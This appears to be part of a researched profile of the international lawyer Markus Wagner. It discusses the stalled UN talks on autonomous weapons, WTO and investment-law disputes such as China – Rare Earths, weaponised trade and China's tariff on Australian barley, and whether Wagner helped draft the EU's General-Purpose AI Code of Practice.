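States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for thirteen years, under a convention that restricts particular conventional weapons. Its 128 parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty. Most wanted to, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), and seven countries, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had pushed to negotiate one within a year. But the convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. After an all-night session that ended on 21 November, the conference asked states only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding.

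The UN talks on autonomous weapons will continue until 2028. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from both the United States and Russia. Wagner made essentially the same argument about responsibility in 2014 as the quotation in Stanciuc's title.

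The weapons have meanwhile developed faster than the talks. In the 2012 chapter, Wagner wrote that no armed force had yet used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. In 2023, Heller listed offensive uses of weapons with a fully autonomous mode in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and by both sides in Ukraine. Russia's Lancet drone can circle an area and strike a preselected target without human intervention, and Ukraine's Punisher can attack on its own when it works with a smaller reconnaissance drone. But Heller notes that people normally supervise both drones, so it is unclear whether either has fought fully autonomously. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, reports that more than 100 countries seeking a treaty pointed to AI-powered weapons already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, though that description could also cover weapons that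 only help a person aim.

Wagner's premise can therefore no longer be assumed. Under the Pentagon's broad definition, it was doubtful even in 2012, because navies had long used automatic defensive guns. Under Wagner's narrower definition, Heller's examples make it likely that autonomous weapons have been used in combat, though they don't prove it for any particular attack.

Wagner's legal argument does not depend on the premise, because the same rules apply however often the weapons are used. The recommendation that countries hold back until they had answers the international community would generally support has held up less well, because armies are using weapons with autonomous modes while more than 100 states are still asking for new law. If armies were willing to publish the data, combat use could at least show how often these weapons make mistakes compared with soldiers, which is the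 evidence missing from the dispute with Heller.

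## Trade law, Warwick and Wollongong, and the EU code on general-purpose AI

At Miami, Wagner studied what lawyers call regulatory space, the freedom governments have to regulate under trade and investment treaties. The question arises when a government restricts a product to protect health or the environment, and a foreign company or an exporting country complains that the restriction breaks a treaty. Wagner's later research on food law builds on this work. The research on trade as a weapon deals with roughly the reverse problem, in which governments use an ordinary trade measure to put pressure on another country.

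### Regulatory space

Wagner (2015), in *Regulatory Space in International Trade Law and International Investment Law*, used the example of Australia's plain-packaging law for cigarettes, which opponents were then challenging under both trade and investment treaties. Only governments can bring WTO complaints, and a government that loses normally has to change its measure but does not pay for past harm. Under an investment treaty, a foreign company can sue the state directly for money. It may argue that a regulation has destroyed so much of its investment's value that the state should pay as if it had seized the property, a claim known as regulatory expropriation. Australia eventually won both disputes, although the investment tribunal dismissed the case without deciding whether the packaging law was lawful.

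Wagner compared investment tribunals' decisions on regulatory expropriation with WTO rulings on health and on international standards. He found that trade law had been better at letting health and the environment count against the goal of freer trade. Investment law was going through a debate that trade law had gone through soon after the WTO began in 1995, and the two fields were starting to converge. In an earlier talk in São Paulo, Wagner had suggested that the WTO's experience could serve as a "useful blueprint" for investment law on public health and the environment, according to the University of Miami's *Professor Markus Wagner Presents Work on Trade and Investment Law in Brazil* (2014).

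Wagner presented a later paper, "Investment Law's Uruguay Moment", according to the university's report *Professor Markus Wagner Presents New Paper on Trade and Investment Law*. The title probably refers to the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO, though Uruguay was also defending its tobacco rules against Philip Morris at the time.

Wagner grants that the two fields have different texts, institutions and communities of experts. These differences make the blueprint harder to follow. The WTO's main treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), lists exceptions for purposes such as health and conservation, but many older investment treaties have no such list. The WTO also had a standing Appellate Body, which could correct panels and build up a consistent line of rulings, whereas the parties to an investment dispute usually appoint a new tribunal. Governments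 drafting new treaties can therefore copy the WTO more easily than arbitrators applying old ones can.

Even within trade law, it is uncertain how much space governments have to regulate. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade covers product rules such as labelling and packaging requirements. Wagner finds four elements in its article 2.2: a regulation must pursue a legitimate objective, must not create unnecessary obstacles to trade and must restrict trade no more than necessary, and the government must consider the risks of not meeting the objective.

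A post on a trade-law blog, *Regulatory Space in International Trade and Investment Law* (2015), quotes this passage and asks what the standard means in a specific case. The blogger prefers article 2.1, which lets governments pursue any policy that is not protectionist. The Appellate Body had never found a breach of article 2.2, so governments still had plenty of room to regulate. The blogger expected serious controversy if the Appellate Body ever condemned a measure under article 2.2 alone.

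A rule made in good faith can satisfy article 2.1 but breach article 2.2 if it is poorly designed. Suppose a government requires an expensive label on all food, domestic and foreign, and hardly any shoppers read it. The rule favours neither domestic nor foreign producers, so it would probably survive article 2.1, but it could be unlawful under article 2.2 if a cheaper label would inform people just as well. Wagner's four elements identify the questions a panel would ask about the label, but they don't predict how it would answer them. Wagner came close to conceding this by noting that none of the recent cases had dealt with regulatory space in much detail.

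### China – Rare Earths

Wagner worked step by step through a dispute over rare earths in *WTO Law and the Right to Regulate* (2014), written for the American Society of International Law. Rare earths are seventeen minerals that manufacturers use in products such as glass, smartphones and flat screens. China had 37% of the world's deposits but accounted for more than 95% of production in 2010. Mining and processing these minerals can contaminate soil and water, and the waste often contains radioactive substances.

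In late 2009 China announced that it would cut exports, with a quota of just over 30,000 tons a year, and it reduced them further in 2010. It also charged export duties and closed several mines. Prices rose sharply, in three cases by more than 15,000% within a year. The European Union, Japan and the United States complained to the WTO that China was keeping the minerals from foreign manufacturers while favouring its own.

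China defended its restrictions under article XX of the GATT rather than arguing that they complied with the ordinary rules. Article XX excuses some otherwise unlawful measures if they are necessary to protect health or relate to the conservation of exhaustible resources. The first obstacle was that the rule on export duties was in paragraph 11.3 of China's Accession Protocol, not in the GATT. The protocol set the terms on which China joined the WTO in 2001. Lawyers call a rule like this "WTO-plus" because it goes beyond what the general agreements require of every member.

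In 2009 the Appellate Body had let China use article XX to defend a breach of another paragraph of the protocol, which expressly preserved China's "right to regulate trade". In 2012 it had refused to do the same for paragraph 11.3, which has no such words. China asked the panel to depart from the 2012 ruling, but in March 2014 the panel followed it. One panelist agreed that China should lose but dissented on this point, reasoning that the WTO agreements form a single package and that only explicit language should remove the defence.

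The panel also considered whether article XX would have excused the duties if it had applied. China argued that higher prices would reduce mining and so protect people's health. But prices rose only abroad, and the panel concluded that the duties supported Chinese manufacturers, who could buy the minerals more cheaply and export finished goods.

The quotas fell under the GATT itself, so China could invoke the exception for conservation, which requires a government to restrict domestic production or consumption as well. The panel examined the system's design more than its effects, and found that the quotas reserved a minimum supply for Chinese industry with no matching limit on domestic users. China pointed out that exporters had not filled the 2012 quota. The panel answered that China could have limited domestic consumption and acted against smuggling instead.

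China appealed, but the Appellate Body agreed that article XX justified neither the duties nor the quotas, according to the law firm Wiley's *WTO Appeals Panel Upholds Finding that China’s Rare Earths Export Restrictions Violate its WTO Obligations*.

Wagner was most interested in what the case meant for countries that had joined the WTO recently. If article XX does not cover a promise in an accession protocol, a newer member may have less freedom to protect health or the environment than a founding member with the same problem. The panel wrote that an interpretation legally preventing members from taking such necessary measures could be "manifestly absurd or unreasonable". It avoided that result by pointing to other measures that China could have taken without discriminating against foreigners.

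That answer works well for export duties, because a duty that only foreigners pay does little to clean up a mine. Pollution limits or a cap on total output would do more. The answer would be less convincing if a country had promised not to use the only effective measure. Looking for the words "right to regulate" in each paragraph also makes a country's freedom depend on how its negotiators happened to phrase a clause, and this is the strongest reason to prefer the dissenter's approach.

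The ruling came more than four years after China announced the cuts. By then several other countries had begun redeveloping their mines, and prices had fallen considerably from their 2011 peak.

### Warwick, Wollongong and the WTO's crisis

Wagner left Miami in May 2016 for Warwick Law School in England, again as an associate professor, and stayed until the end of September 2018. Wagner started at the University of Wollongong on 15 October 2018 and became a full professor on 1 January 2024. The university's profile, as stored in November 2025, also lists Wagner as director of its Transnational Law and Policy Centre since June 2021 and as the law school's research director since February 2022. Wagner was acting dean of the school from May to June and from July to August 2024, which may have been a single term of about four months.

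Outside the university, Wagner became Executive Vice-President of the Society of International Economic Law in July 2018 and was re-elected in 2021. Wagner also co-founded the *Journal of Law & Geoeconomics* and is one of its editors-in-chief. Geoeconomics is the use of economic power for geopolitical ends. Until 2023 Wagner was an associate editor of the *Journal of World Investment and Trade*. Wagner has held visiting posts in Bogotá, São Paulo, Hamburg and elsewhere, including at a centre in Chongqing that specialises in WTO disputes. These details are correct as of November 2025, and some of the offices may have changed since.

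Soon after Wagner arrived in Australia, the WTO system they had recommended as a model for investment law began to break down. The United States was blocking new appointments to the Appellate Body, which needed three members to hear a case. In July 2019 Wagner and the trade lawyer Weihuan Zhou published "The WTO Dispute Settlement System: Just another Victim on the Road to Tomorrow's GATT?" in the *International Law Association Reporter*. A University of New South Wales publication list includes it along with "Triage Care for the WTO", from May 2019.

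The first title refers to the system before 1995, when a government that lost a case under the GATT could stop the other members from adopting the ruling. The WTO's founders removed that veto and added a right of appeal. In December 2019 the Appellate Body was left with too few members to hear new appeals, so a losing government could leave a case unresolved by appealing, which restored much of the old veto.

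The breakdown also weakens the case for using the WTO as a model. Trade law accommodated health and the environment partly because one permanent body could develop the law from case to case. But that arrangement also let one powerful member stop the whole system by refusing to fill seats. Investment tribunals are less consistent, but no single government can shut them all down this way.

### Weaponised trade

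Governments were by then using trade more openly to put pressure on one another. The University of Newcastle's *Securing Australia's economic future amidst global uncertainty* (2021) announced a project on the subject, with funding from the Australian Department of Defence. Lisa Toohey, a trade lawyer at Newcastle, led the team, which included Wagner and Elizabeth Thurbon of UNSW. Wagner's profile describes them as leading the Weaponised Trade project, while the University of Wollongong's *Introducing the Weaponised Trade Project Team* calls Wagner one of its principal investigators. The profile may describe a later stage, since the original grant was for two years.

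According to the University of Wollongong's *The Weaponised Trade Project*, the project's researchers planned to analyse existing data, collect new data on how well the people and organisations affected could respond, and run a Delphi process to produce policy recommendations. In a Delphi process, experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others said, usually without knowing who said it. The team's first paper mapped the issues for Australia.

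The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, published Wagner's policy brief *Weaponised Trade* in 2022. The WTO's summary of the brief defines weaponised trade as "the manipulation of existing trade relations to advance geopolitical objectives". Wagner writes in the brief that geopolitical confrontation and economic fragmentation were undermining a trade regime that had long been a calm place for specialists. The brief's three examples are Russia's cuts to energy deliveries to Europe, China's sanctions on Australian products, and the trade war between China and the United States.

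Barley was the hardest-hit Australian product in 2020. Michael Zhou and Thomas Pantle (2020), in *China's economic coercion*, report that China put an 80.5% tariff on a trade worth $1.4 billion. Chinese buyers imported $19 million of Australian barley in June 2019 and just over $1 million in June 2020, the first month after the tariff. Two months are weak evidence for a seasonal crop, but few exporters could stay competitive with a tariff that nearly doubled the price of their product.

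The case fits Wagner's definition only if China acted for geopolitical reasons, and that is hard to prove. China's official reason for the tariff was to counter subsidies and dumping, which means selling goods abroad below their normal price. WTO rules allow extra duties against both after an investigation. The timing looked like retaliation, because China imposed the tariff in May 2020, weeks after Australia had called for an international inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. But the Chinese investigation had begun in 2018. China may have had a real complaint about prices and also welcomed the chance to punish Australia. It lifted the tariff in 2023, as relations improved.

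In the rare earths dispute, the WTO panel found that China's export quotas favoured Chinese manufacturers, which makes them protectionist. They would count as weaponised trade only if China also meant them to give it power over other countries. A WTO panel can often reject a measure without deciding what the government intended, because a quota that breaks the rules is unlawful whether it was meant to help domestic manufacturers or to intimidate other countries. Wagner's concept therefore takes account of motives that the legal rules leave out, but applying it requires evidence of those motives, which governments have good reason to hide.

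*Global weaponised trade and economic coercion case studies database* (Toohey and Wagner, 2025) covers cases from 2008 to the end of 2024 in which someone with a stake in the matter alleged that a government had used economic coercion. Including a case implies no judgement about whether the measure was lawful or legitimate. Relying on allegations is a sensible way to avoid guessing at motives, but it means that a count of the cases measures how often people complained. The database may miss a government that gives in quietly to a threat and include several complaints from one that protests loudly about an ordinary tariff.

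In February 2025 Wagner published "Trump's Trade Wars" in the Madras Courier, a piece about US tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China and the danger of a global trade war. Canada and Mexico were close partners of the United States and had a free trade agreement with it, so weaponised trade is not limited to rivals.

### Cultivated meat and food law

Wagner's other current subject is cultivated meat, which producers make by growing animal cells in a tank, without raising and slaughtering an animal for each batch. It again raises the problem of regulatory space. Wagner studies how countries regulate cultivated meat at home and internationally, and how trade law could accommodate sustainable food systems. Wagner's profile presents this as an extension of earlier work on non-tariff trade barriers, including rules on toxic substances.

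A government that banned cultivated meat as unsafe would need scientific proof, a requirement Wagner examined in his earlier work on food safety. If its stated aim were to protect traditional farming or respect consumers' moral objections, laboratory tests would be largely irrelevant. A panel would also have to decide whether cultivated and conventional beef are similar enough that a country must treat them alike. Competition between them in shops would support equal treatment, but the different method of production might count against it, especially if shoppers care how the meat is made.

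### The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

It is unconfirmed whether Wagner took part in drafting the EU's General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice. The code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories.

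The phrase "independent expert" probably causes confusion because people used it for two different roles. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits 13 independent experts with developing the code, with input from over 1,000 stakeholders. The Commission's AI Office selected these 13, who chaired or vice-chaired four working groups and wrote three drafts before the final version of 10 July 2025.

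But in its 2024 announcement of the opening meeting, the Commission also counted "independent experts" among the nearly 1,000 people there. Ordinary participants applied to the AI Office, which checked that they were eligible. They could then join working groups and comment on drafts. The law firm VdA announced that two of its lawyers would take part "as Independent Experts", although neither was a chair or vice-chair.

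Wagner was not one of the 13 people on the Commission's list. The only Markus on it is Markus Anderljung, a Swedish researcher who was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal risk management. The same 13 people signed the first draft, by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Wagner is also not on the European Commission's November 2026 list of the 60 members of the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a separate body that advises on enforcement. The lawyer is easy to confuse with another Markus Wagner, who researches AI at Monash University in Melbourne, but that researcher's profile does not mention the code either.

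Wagner's Wollongong profile from November 2025, four months after the code came out, lists editorial and advisory posts in some detail but no role in the code. It would almost certainly have included leading a working group. Wagner could still have been an ordinary participant, since the profile might have left out joining meetings or commenting on a draft. A statement from Wagner or the AI Office's list of participants could show whether Wagner took part.
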